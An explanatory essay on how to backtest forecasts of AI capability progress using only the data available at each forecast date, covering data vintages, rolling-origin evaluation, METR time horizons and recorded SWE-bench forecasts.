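# Backtesting AI forecasts with only the data available at the time

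## What a pseudo-out-of-sample backtest is

A pseudo-out-of-sample backtest tests a forecasting method on the past. The tester chooses a past date, gives the method only what people knew on that date, and compares the resulting forecast with what followed. The test is called "pseudo" because the tester already knows what happened. Economists test forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment this way. The same procedure applies to forecasts of AI progress, such as a trend line through test scores, and to warning indicators, which are measured quantities meant to signal a development in advance.

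A well-known chart of AI progress shows why a backtest should use only what was known at the time. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of software task each major AI model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a skilled human, and plots the results against the models' release dates. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie near a straight line that starts with GPT-2 in 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the task length doubled about every 207 days. Suppose someone now takes METR's data, leaves out every model after 2023, draws a line through the rest and finds that it runs close to the later points. This would not show that a forecaster in 2023 could have predicted the later models, because the measure was not introduced until 2025.

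No forecaster in 2023 had those points. METR published its first estimates in March 2025, and Kwa and colleagues had to build a new set of very short tasks to measure models from before 2023. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so a later model stands in for it at GPT-3's release date. In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured two versions of GPT-4 on a larger set of tasks and lowered their estimates from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Together with higher estimates for some recent models, this shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. The line that looks so accurate today therefore relies partly on measurements made two or three years after the date it is supposed to forecast from.

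### The basic terms

*In-sample fit* is the agreement between a rule and the data that set its parameters. METR's trend line has the form

$$\log h_i = \alpha + \beta D_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the task length for model $i$ and $D_i$ is its release date. Least-squares regression picks the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that bring the line as close as possible to all the points together, so some closeness comes for free. An *out-of-sample forecast* concerns data that had no part in setting the parameters.

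Holding data back tests forecasting only if the held-back data are later than the data used to make the forecast. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, hold back a fifth of the data at a time to see which statistical curve best predicts whether a model will succeed. Their curves don't use release dates, so the test helps assess how well METR's points are estimated, but not whether the trend through them will continue.

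The data held back to test a forecast must come from after some date, called the *forecast origin*. The *lead* is the time from the origin to the date being forecast. (Most of the forecasting literature calls this the "horizon", which could be confused with METR's time horizon.) The *outcome* is the later value or event used to score the forecast.

A *vintage* is a dataset exactly as it stood on a given date, before later additions and corrections. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, a study of US inflation forecasts, give a compact way to write down what a vintage contains. Let $y_t^{(v)}$ be the value for period $t$ in vintage $v$. The value "as of" some date $\tau$ is then

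$$y_t^{\mathrm{asof}(\tau)} = y_t^{(v^*)},$$

where $v^*$ is the most recent vintage that had come out by $\tau$. Applied to METR's figures, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a value of 5.4 minutes as of December 2025 and 3.5 minutes as of February 2026. As of December 2024 it has no value.

The relevant date is the *knowledge date*, when a figure became public, which can be well after the event it describes. Vintages therefore tend to have what economists call a ragged edge, with recent values present for some series and missing for others. AI data have one too. After its May 2026 update, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as results come in, listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate.

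The *information set* is everything that a forecaster could have known at the origin, including the vintage and the statistical methods, theories and experience of the time. *Look-ahead* is any use of information from after the origin. It can be obvious, as when the data for a forecast dated 2023 include a score from 2026. It can also enter through a choice that seems to involve no data, such as drawing an exponential curve rather than another kind.

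### Diebold's four grades

The economist Francis Diebold sorted evaluations by how much look-ahead they let in. Diebold (2022), in *Real-Time Real Economic Activity*, lists four approaches, from the least to the most credible:

1. **Full sample, final revised data.** The tester fits the rule once, to everything. Later outcomes help to set the parameters, and every value carries all its later corrections. This is in-sample fit under another name.
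2. **Expanding sample, final revised data.** At each origin the tester fits the rule only to periods up to that date, and the sample grows as the origin moves forward. Later periods are gone, but later corrections to the earlier periods remain. A METR trend cut off at the end of 2023 would still contain the GPT-4 values from 2026.
3. **Expanding sample, vintage data.** The tester also puts back the values that were in circulation at each origin. What still gets in is later knowledge about method: which variables to use, how to transform them, what kind of curve to fit.
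4. **Expanding sample, vintage information.** The tester scores forecasts that somebody actually made and stored at the time. Later knowledge cannot reach the forecast any more. It can still affect the evaluation, since somebody decides afterwards which stored forecasts to score and which version of the outcome to score them against.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, gives an AI example of a check by release date. It fits METR's trend to frontier models released before what it calls the coding-agent break, then compares the prediction with later models. Selecting by release date excludes the later models from the fit, but it doesn't exclude later measurements of the earlier models. The paper presents the result only as a test of how the earlier trend tracked later benchmark results.

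Even a careful backtest on vintage data can include some hindsight. *MACROCAST* (2026) tests a forecasting model on monthly vintages of US economic data, with origins from August 1999 to December 2024. According to a footnote, the rules for transforming each series and the list of series to exclude come from a 2016 article, which based them on the full revised sample. The earliest forecasts therefore depend on choices published some 17 years later. The paper calls this a minor deviation and standard practice. It probably is minor, but checking the vintage data alone would not have revealed it.

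Diebold writes that economists typically regard vintage data as the gold standard, though few use them. On his argument, only stored forecasts are fully credible, because data are not the only thing that improves with time. Forecasters change how often they re-estimate their models, how they treat outliers and how strongly they penalise extreme parameter values. Experience also leads them to add some indicators and drop others. A tester who restores the old data but uses present-day methods and judgement therefore gives the past forecaster help that nobody had at the time. Real forecasts also suffer from late releases, software bugs and mistakes, which a reconstruction leaves out.

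His own example is an index of US business conditions that he helped to design and that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has published since December 2008. Zero on the index means average growth, and its lows in the recessions of 1973–75 and 2007–09 were between −4 and −5. On 8 May 2020, after dreadful employment figures for April, it fell to −36.2. It stayed far below zero for the rest of the month and turned positive only on 5 June. But when the bank recalculated the whole path on 26 June, the new path showed the recovery beginning in early to mid-May. Anyone who judged the index by the June path would wrongly conclude that it had shown readers the recovery at that time.

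A good reconstruction from vintage data could close much of that gap, as long as the tester also had the 2020 version of the model. Diebold argues for going further and using stored forecasts, but he does not measure how much more that would change a verdict. His reasoning applies fairly easily to AI. METR chose an exponential trend after comparing it with linear and hyperbolic curves on models up to March 2025, so a backtest that starts in 2023 and assumes exponential growth relies on a choice informed by later data. The estimation method has also changed. METR (2026) describes a March 2026 correction that cut recent models' values by up to 20%.

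### One name for each kind of test

Researchers use the same terms for different kinds of backtest. Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, uses "pseudo out-of-sample" for tests on the final data cut off at the origin. *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* (2022) uses nearly the same words for re-estimation on old vintages. Diebold uses "pseudo real time" to mean vintage data, whereas Michael Clements, in his section of *Forecasting*, the survey by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), uses it to mean the latest data cut off at the origin.

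From here on, "backtest" means any forecast reconstructed after the fact. A "pseudo-out-of-sample backtest" uses vintage data (Diebold's grade 3), as nearly as the surviving records allow. A "truncated-data backtest" uses present-day data cut off at the origin (grade 2). A "recorded forecast" (grade 4) is made and stored before the outcome.

How much the choice between truncated and vintage data matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Agyekum and Obese ran eight inflation models on both and found small differences in accuracy, nearly all of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. The choice did change which variables a model relied on. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, and scored how strongly each of nine predictors moved its forecasts. With revised data, inflation in the PCE index, the Federal Reserve's preferred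 price measure, ranked first with a score of 0.778. With the data available at the time, it ranked sixth with a score of 0.039.

The twentyfold swing deserves some caution. In that study's data, the difference between the first and final figures has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points for PCE inflation, against 0.1 for consumer prices. The PCE figure is implausibly large for revisions to an official price index, and changes in the index's base year may account for part of it. But Pfarrhofer, using other models and data for both the euro area and the United States, also found that the ranking of models could change between truncated and real-time data. So truncated data may be good enough for checking only whether a trend line stayed within a certain error, but they are riskier for identifying which indicator gave the warning.

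### The AI quantities

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a *leaderboard* is a running table of models' scores on one or more benchmarks. Models now reach the top of individual benchmarks quickly. Kwa and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to compare systems as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 on any single benchmark.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers often do not publish it, so outsiders estimate it, for instance from the hardware and the length of the training run.

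*Elicitation* is whatever testers do to draw out what a model can do: the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget, and the scaffold (the surrounding program that lets a model act over many steps). METR chooses a scaffold on a small set of development tasks before running the main test. The choice can change a result. On the same tasks, METR measured GPT-4o at 9.2 minutes with its older testing software and 6.0 minutes with its newer software.

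METR's *time horizon* is the task length in the chart described above. METR runs a model several times on each task and fits the curve

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time that the task takes a skilled human, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. (This $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with task length and has nothing to do with the slope of the trend line.) At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It does not measure how long a model can work unattended, and METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

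The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Like METR's measure, it draws on item-response theory, a family of techniques from educational testing that jointly estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the index can include many benchmarks because it is not tied to an outside unit such as human time, but this also makes its values harder to interpret. Re-estimating the index can also change the scores of old models.

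### Why backtest AI forecasts at all

Even if recorded forecasts are better evidence, there are too few of them to replace reconstruction. Diebold remarks that long recorded series are rare even in economics, and METR's chart had run for only 14 months when METR added its last point in May 2026.

The forecasts that do exist are often for distant dates. Kwa and colleagues extrapolate their trend to a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. This is a recorded forecast in Diebold's sense, and an earlier arrival would count against it, but the forecast period has not begun. Its date of record also needs care, because the paper's current text covers OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its results in April 2025, so not all of the wording can date from the first version in March.

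A backtest lets the tester use many forecast origins, whereas the record of actual forecasts offers one or two. It also lets the tester compare rival rules over the same years, including rules that nobody had thought of at the time. The work required varies. *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* avoided old data vintages because using them would have meant estimating 4,600 models instead of 100 at each lead, and because vintages for many countries outside the United States were difficult or impossible to find. Refitting an AI trend line takes only a moment, so the main obstacle for AI is missing vintages.

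A backtest is also more informative when a rule fails than when it succeeds. Clements warns that revised data may exaggerate how well a model forecasts, and choosing a method with hindsight probably has the same effect. There is little reason to use a rule that forecasts badly even with these advantages. If a rule does well, the tester still has to find out how much of its success came from them.

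## Moving the forecast date through history

A forecast from one past date can turn out right or wrong by luck. In rolling-origin evaluation, a tester repeats the same forecast from a series of dates and examines all the errors together. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of when combining several forecasting models is worthwhile, forecasters widely regard this design as the most appropriate because the repeated forecasts cover different conditions, such as jumps in level and changes of trend. For AI, a tester might start in January 2023, move forward three months at a time, and forecast the best score on some benchmark a year ahead. By late 2026, the tester would have a dozen errors to examine.

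### The procedure

Suppose a rule draws a curve through the scores of the leading models. Model $i$ has release date $D_i$ and score $y_i$, and $a_i$ is the knowledge date of that score.

1. Choose the forecast origins $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots, \tau_K$ and the leads $\ell$, for example 6 and 12 months.
2. At origin $\tau$, build the information set $I_\tau$. Its numerical part holds every pair $(D_i, y_i)$ with $a_i \le \tau$. If several scores for one model had come out by then, use the latest.
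3. Select the frontier models $F_\tau$ again. These are the models in $I_\tau$ that scored at least as high as every model with an earlier release date.
4. Refit the curve $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The fitted values $\hat\theta_\tau$ are those that make $\sum_{i \in F_\tau} (y_i - f_\theta(D_i))^2$ as small as possible. Re-tune everything else that the rule leaves open, such as the treatment of outliers, using only $I_\tau$.
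5. Read the forecast off the curve: $\hat y_{\tau+\ell \mid \tau} = f_{\hat\theta_\tau}(\tau+\ell)$. The subscript means "for date $\tau+\ell$, made at $\tau$".
6. Compute the error $e_{\tau,\ell} = \hat y_{\tau+\ell \mid \tau} - y_{\tau+\ell}$, where $y_{\tau+\ell}$ is the outcome in a version that the tester named beforehand.
7. Move to the next origin and repeat steps 2 to 6. At the end, summarise the errors separately for each lead.

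Most of the labour goes into step 2, for which *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also calls for vintage data.

Step 3 is nearly harmless if the curve runs over release dates, because a later release can't change whether an older model led the field when it came out, although a later re-measurement can. If the curve runs over training compute, the frontier consists of models that no rival had beaten with less compute. A strong 2025 model trained with little compute can then remove a 2023 model from the frontier, so a tester who selects the frontier once, from the full dataset, lets the 2025 model affect a forecast dated 2023.

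The same thing can happen when testers prepare the data before fitting. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns about smoothing or normalising a whole series before splitting it by date. An index that puts many AI benchmarks on one scale is such a normalisation, so the tester has to re-estimate it at every origin.

When re-tuning the rule at each origin, the tester may use only those earlier errors that a forecaster could already have seen. With a lead of 12 months, a forecast from January 2024 has no known error until January 2025, so that error can't guide the settings in July 2024. The tester also can't pick the settings that did best over the whole test and report that score. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) explains that choosing features or thresholds by their test results inflates the apparent skill, even if the model never trained on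 the test data.

### Which data to fit, and where to put the origins

An expanding window keeps all the data up to the origin, while a fixed-length window keeps only, say, the last two years. *The cost of ensembling* reports that most practitioners prefer the expanding kind, especially for short series, because it wastes nothing. AI series are short, and the cost of throwing data away is easy to calculate. For a straight trend line with slope $\beta$, the standard error of the estimated slope is

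$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (D_i - \bar D)^2}},$$

where $s$ is the typical scatter of the points around the line and $\bar D$ is the average release date. For $n$ models spread evenly over $T$ years, the sum under the root is about $nT^2/12$. Halving the window halves both $n$ and $T$, so the sum falls to an eighth and the standard error rises by a factor of $\sqrt 8$, or about 2.8.

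That is a serious drawback, but an expanding window can also do badly if the trend has changed. METR's trend has been steeper since 2023 than over the whole series, so a line fitted to all the points would tend to forecast too low because it includes the slower early years. A fixed window would pick up the faster pace sooner, but its slope would be much less certain. The tester can run both, provided they report both results.

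Forecast dates can be spaced by the calendar or by the number of model releases. Calendar spacing, such as the first day of each quarter, keeps every lead time the same length, so a 12-month error in 2023 is comparable to one in 2025, but some quarters may have no new frontier model to test. Sorting the models by release date and splitting them into groups of equal size guarantees something to test in each round. However, the groups cover unequal periods, so lead times shrink as releases become more frequent. The group boundaries also depend on which models are in the dataset, which was usually decided after the forecast date.

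### Delays and shared errors

Scores are often published weeks or months after the model is released. If the knowledge dates are available, the condition $a_i \le \tau$ excludes scores that were not yet known at the origin. If they aren't, the tester can impose a gap $g$ and leave out every model released less than $g$ before the origin. With a gap of three months and a lead of six, the curve has to extend nine months past its last data point. The gap also delays re-tuning, because nobody can compute the error of a forecast for date $\tau+\ell$ until about $\tau+\ell+g$.

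A dozen forecasts do not amount to a dozen independent tests. Suppose that progress departs from the trend through independent monthly surprises of equal size on average. The error of a 12-month forecast is then the sum of 12 surprises. Two forecasts made three months apart share nine of them, so their errors have a correlation of $9/12 = 0.75$. For forecasts six and nine months apart, the correlations are 0.50 and 0.25. If $\rho_j$ is the correlation between errors $j$ origins apart, $n$ forecasts tell us as much about the average error as

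$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{j}{n}\right)\rho_j}$$

independent ones. For 12 quarterly origins this comes to about 3.3. Even that is optimistic, since neighbouring forecasts also use mostly the same data and share whatever mistake those data put into the slope. Adding benchmarks helps less than one might hope, because a single strong model tends to raise the scores on all of them.

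Economists' standard correction for this is to use heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent (HAC) intervals, which allow for errors that are correlated and vary in size. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) uses them to test forecasts of stock returns 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The method estimates the correlations from the errors themselves, and a dozen AI forecasts are too few to do that well. A simpler check is to use only origins at least one lead apart, though there are few of them.

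Moving the forecast date through history gives fewer tests at longer lead times. *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (2025) sets aside 20 years of mortality data for testing with an expanding window, and gets 20 forecasts one year ahead, 19 two years ahead, and so on down to a single forecast 20 years ahead. An AI benchmark with three years of history allows plenty of tests at three months and hardly any at two years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cautions that a forecaster that does well at short range may not do well at longer range.

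### Scoring the forecasts

The right error measure depends on the quantity. A time horizon grows by doubling, so its error belongs on a logarithmic scale:

$$e = \log_2\!\left(\hat h / h\right),$$

where $\hat h$ is the forecast and $h$ the outcome. An error of $+1$ means a forecast twice too high and $-1$ means one half as high as it should have been. In plain minutes, the most recent and largest values would drown out everything else. Multiplying the error by the doubling time turns it into calendar time: if the doubling time is 200 days, an error of $-1$ means that progress ran about 200 days ahead of the forecast.

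A benchmark score cannot go below 0 or above 1, and the usual measure is the root mean squared error,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}_\ell = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_\tau e_{\tau,\ell}^2},$$

with $n_\ell$ the number of forecasts at lead $\ell$. An RMSE of 0.10 means errors of roughly 10 percentage points, with large misses weighing more than small ones. It has a weakness near the limits of the scale. When every model scores between 95% and 99%, any sensible rule gets a small RMSE, and such easy cases can flatter the average. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* goes as far as to say that every measure proposed so far can break down on some kind of series, which is a good reason to report more than one.

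Forecasts with ranges need a further check. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, and for 80% intervals it should be close to 80%. Small samples make this a weak test. With ten independent forecasts, a well-calibrated forecaster gets six or more hits 97% of the time, but someone whose "80%" intervals catch only 60% of outcomes also gets six or more hits 63% of the time. Very wide intervals pass easily too. The interval score deals with width by charging for it. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$,

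$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0),$$

and lower is better. For an 80% interval, $\alpha = 0.2$, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the range costs as much as ten points of width.

These numbers mean little without something to compare them with. Forecasters, including Petropoulos and colleagues in their survey, call this comparison "benchmarking", although in AI a benchmark is a set of test questions. The most common naive rule predicts no change. AI scores have mostly risen, so that rule is easy to beat, and a fairer comparison is a rule that predicts the recent trend will continue. If the RMSE of a method is $R$ and that of the naive rule is $R_0$, then $1 - R/R_0$ is the share of the naive error that the method removes. Removing 5% of that error over three or four independent periods is not enough to show that a sophisticated method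 is better.

### Six methods on 38 models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) appear to have published the most thorough backtest of this kind for AI benchmark scores, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used it to choose a method for forecasting how well AI agents would do at software work, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The test data covered 38 language models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (varied reasoning puzzles), MATH level 5 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning over long stories) and MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge).

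The paper's six methods start from either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute. Developers often train small models on more data than is efficient, to make them cheaper to run, so the paper converts each model's compute into the smallest amount that would have given the same training result.

Two of the methods predict the benchmark score directly from the input $x$ with an S-shaped curve, $y = \sigma(ax+b)$, fitted to the frontier models. The other four first predict an intermediate measure of general ability, $z$, with a straight line, $z = cx+d$, fitted to the frontier models. They then predict the score from $z$ with an S-curve, $y = \sigma(ez+f)$, fitted to all the models. The idea is that general ability rises steadily, while the score on any one benchmark rises slowly at first, then faster, and then flattens near the top.

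One candidate for $z$ is PC-1, the first principal component. Imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of the columns that spreads the models out most, and PC-1 is each model's value on that combination. The paper cites earlier work in which this one number accounted for around 80% of the variation in scores. The other candidate is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see the answers of two models and pick the better one. Elo ratings come from chess. In the standard version, a model with rating $R_A$ beats one with rating $R_B$ with probability

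$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Only differences count, and Pimpale and colleagues note that a rating has no meaning outside the pool of models in which the site calculated it.

They sorted the models by release date and split the list into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, then fitted it to the first three and forecast the fourth. This is an expanding window with three forecast origins, spaced by number of models.

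First they tested the second link alone, using the S-curve to predict each later model's benchmark score from its actual ability. Over all models, the RMSE was 0.068 from PC-1, 0.080 from Elo, 0.102 from compute and 0.146 from release date. For PC-1, they left out the benchmark under test and recalculated the component from the data up to each boundary, as step 4 requires. This test shows that one kind of test result predicts another, but it isn't a forecast of the future, since nobody knows the Elo rating of a model that does not exist yet.

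The full test ran from the input to the benchmark score and counted errors only for frontier models:

| Input | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

The simplest rule here, a curve over release dates, is close to "the recent trend continues". Going through Elo removes 24% of its error, and going through PC-1 removes 34%. Release date did much better in this test than in the first one. That makes sense because the best model's performance at any given time tracks the date, whereas small, weak models come out every month, so their release dates are a poor guide to their performance. The compute methods had an advantage not shown in the table, since they used the later models' actual compute, which a real forecaster would also have had to forecast. The 0.197 error for compute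 through Elo probably comes from the step that predicts Elo from compute, since Elo predicted scores well enough in the earlier test.

It is unclear how reliable the ranking is. Pimpale and colleagues say the frontier errors are likely to be noisy because there are so few points, and they skipped any group that had no frontier model. Three origins and six overlapping benchmarks are hardly enough to distinguish 0.082 from 0.095, though they may be enough to distinguish either from 0.197.

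The design keeps later models out of each fit, but it doesn't limit the fit to data available at the time. The appendix gives a single Elo rating and a single score per benchmark for each model, which suggests that all the figures come from one later snapshot. Going by the release dates, the three boundaries fall at about January, March and May 2024. MMLU-Pro did not appear until June 2024, so nobody could have fitted a curve to its scores at any of the three origins. An Elo rating from a later snapshot also reflects votes and rival models from after the origin. On Diebold's scale this is grade 2, a truncated-data backtest. Recalculating PC-1 at each boundary removes one source of look-ahead but doesn't raise the whole test to grade 3.

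The backtest's short leads are a bigger worry for the forecasts that came next. In the first two rounds, the models to be forecast came out within about two months of the boundary. Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo, their second-best combination, to forecast agent benchmarks up to two years ahead. They passed over PC-1 because many frontier models lacked the necessary benchmark scores, while nearly all had an Elo rating. The backtest had not covered leads that long or benchmarks on which a model has to act over many steps.

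### The forecast for January 2026

Because the paper came out in February 2025, its forecasts are recorded ones, and some of them have come due. The clearest concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for which a model has to write a working fix. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. (Their introduction has 55% and 85% for early 2026, too small a difference to matter here.)

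Low elicitation meant their own simple scaffold, with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, a limit of 50 messages, and no additional inference compute (computing power spent while answering). High elicitation meant the best results on public leaderboards, where developers could use any scaffold. The distinction matters for scoring because Epoch AI concluded that performance on this benchmark depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's ability.

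The closest match for the low-elicitation forecast is the "bash-only" leaderboard, where, according to SWE-bench, every model runs in the same minimal agent with only a command line. In the dated results reproduced in *SWE-ABS* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus led with 74.4% on 24 November 2025, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 74.2%, and GPT-5.2 followed in December with 69.0%. For high elicitation, the best leaderboard entry in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) is an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, with 79.2% on 5 December 2025. Anthropic reported 80.9% for that model, a figure that There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* dates to 24 November.

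| Elicitation | Forecast | Best result published by 1 January 2026 | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 74.4% | −20.4 |
| High, public leaderboard | 87% | 79.2% | +7.8 |
| High, developer's own figure | 87% | 80.9% | +6.1 |

The low forecast fell far short of the actual result. Some of the gap could come from differences between simple scaffolds. GPT-4o scored 23.2% on the bash-only leaderboard and 20.6% in the paper's runs, though the model versions differed. Another scaffold, on a Princeton leaderboard page titled *SWE-bench Verified*, got 38.0% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 29.8% from GPT-4o, five to nine points more than in the paper's runs. Even a nine-point difference would explain less than half of the gap.

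Reasoning models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer, explain some of the rest. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast did not allow for these models and might be too conservative. The winning Claude 4.5 Opus entry ran at a medium reasoning setting, so it did not strictly meet their definition of low elicitation. But Claude 4 Opus, whose entry lists no reasoning setting, had reached 67.6% by August 2025, almost 14 points above the forecast for January 2026.

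One forecast was much too low and the other too high. The paper predicted a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate agents, but the actual gap was only five to seven. The makers of the minimal agent offer an explanation on PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page, where they write that they put a lot of work into special tools and interfaces in 2024, but that more capable models no longer needed much of it a year later. Curves fitted separately to each level of elicitation could not show the two converging.

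The paper does better against naive rules on the low forecast than on the high one. A "no change" forecast from the 33% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored in the simple scaffold would have missed by 41 points, about twice the paper's error. For high elicitation, the paper cites 62.2% as the best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a "no change" forecast from there would have missed by 17 points. The advantage shrinks if developers' own announcements count, because OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3 before the forecast, only 9.2 points below the eventual 80.9%.

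A straight line through two leaderboard entries listed in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, 22.4% on 2 April 2024 and 62.8% on 28 February 2025, would reach 100% by January 2026. The second entry dates from a few days before the forecasting paper's second version. On a log-odds scale, $\log(y/(1-y))$, which keeps the score below 100%, the line gives 90%, or 93% if the second point is instead the 55.0% of 2 December 2024. The forecasting paper's 87% was closer to the actual score than these two log-odds estimates, by three to six points. Human forecasters did about as well as the paper. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the median of 421 forecasts for the end of 2025 was 88%.

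The backtest's RMSE of 0.095 suggested errors of nine or ten points. The high forecast's error was below that range, and the low forecast's was double it. Two errors from one forecast date and one benchmark cannot establish how reliable the method is, but they are consistent with the suspicion that accuracy at a two-month lead is a poor guide to accuracy at ten months.

The choice of outcome could have changed these numbers. In February 2026 the bash-only leaderboard had new results, and a chart posted by the programmer Simon Willison shows Claude 4.5 Opus at 76.8% with a high reasoning setting. According to SWE-bench, results from versions 1 and 2 of its agent are not necessarily comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that an upgrade to Epoch's own scaffold that month also raised scores significantly. Scoring a January forecast against either set of results would count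 improvements in the testing as progress made by January. The lower scores in *SWE-ABS* would also be unsuitable, because the forecast was about the benchmark's original tests. *SWE-ABS* tightened those tests, which had accepted some wrong fixes, and this cut the leading score to 58.0%, close to the forecast of 54%.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that agents would reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation and January 2028 with low elicitation. The high-elicitation date was about right. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, is listed at 93.9% on LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* page. The low-elicitation date was much too late. By 1 September 2026, 16 months before that date, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in the same kind of minimal agent.

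## Restoring benchmark scores to a past date

A rolling backtest works only if the tester knows which scores were public at each forecast origin. AI datasets usually give the day a model came out but not the day its score appeared. For example, a table Epoch AI publishes with its capabilities index has columns for a model version's release date and publication date but none for the date of its score.

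### Two dates for every score

Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, sets out a record for economic data that suits benchmark scores just as well. Each entry holds the series, the period it describes, the value, and the first and last days on which that value was current. For a benchmark, the row needs the model and its release date, the exact version of the benchmark, the score, the test setup, who ran the test, the knowledge date $a$, and the date $s$ on which another value replaced it. The value as of an origin $\tau$ is the one with

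$$a \le \tau < s.$$

If nothing has replaced a value, $s$ stays blank and the row counts as current. Four rows from figures given earlier show how this works:

| Model and release | Benchmark version | Score | Setup | Run by | Public from | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | METR, first task set | 5.4 min | METR scaffold | METR | March 2025 | January 2026 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | METR, larger task set | 3.5 min | METR scaffold | METR | January 2026 | |
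| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 74.4% | Minimal agent, medium reasoning | SWE-bench | November 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 76.8% | Minimal agent, high reasoning | SWE-bench | February 2026 | |

If the origin is 31 December 2025, a filter on release date keeps all four rows, since both models were out by then. If the tester's table holds only the newest figure for each model, as many do, the filter returns 3.5 minutes and 76.8%, both of which date from 2026. The as-of query returns 5.4 minutes and 74.4%. With an origin a year earlier, the filter still returns a value for GPT-4, but the as-of query returns no values.

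The two runs used different reasoning settings, so the 76.8% score does not replace the 74.4%. An as-of query for February 2026 or later returns both, and the tester has to decide which setup the forecast is about. If the table had no column for the setup, the tester would not see that there was a choice to make, and the 2.4-point difference would look like a correction or, worse, like progress.

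The replacement date is itself later knowledge, so Ahmed uses it only to pick the right row and never as an input to the forecast. A rule that gave less weight to scores that someone later corrected would break this condition, even if every score came from the right date. Ahmed also requires that any change over time use two values from the same vintage. In METR's case, the growth from GPT-4 to a newer model has to come from one task set, because taking GPT-4's value from the old set and the newer model's from the new one would mix progress with re-measurement.

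Some datasets keep only the best score across several settings. Epoch AI does this in its index, so that a model gets credit for the most it can do. If $y_{m,b,k}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ with setting $k$, and $a_{m,b,k}$ is its knowledge date, the best score known at the origin is

$$y_{m,b}(\tau) = \max\{\,y_{m,b,k} : a_{m,b,k} \le \tau\,\}.$$

This value can only rise as people try more settings, so a present-day table tends to make old models look better than they did at the time, even if nobody has corrected anything.

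### Where old scores survive

Anyone testing AI forecasts has to piece together past benchmark scores from several kinds of source. Economists, by contrast, can get past values from ALFRED, an archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that stores each published figure with the dates on which it was current.

Preprint servers keep every dated version of a paper, so the first version shows which of its scores were public on that date. The latest version can include newer results. For example, the current text of METR's paper covers a model released after the first version. Model cards and company announcements are riskier because a company can edit them without keeping the old text.

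Many leaderboards store their results in a public code repository, where each change leaves a dated entry. These dates don't prove when a result became public, because they usually come from the contributor's own computer and the repository may have been private at the time. The results may also be stored in a separate database. Epoch AI has put the code for its index in a public repository, according to its *Overview*, but reconstructing the index as it stood on a past date requires the scores used in it as well as the old code.

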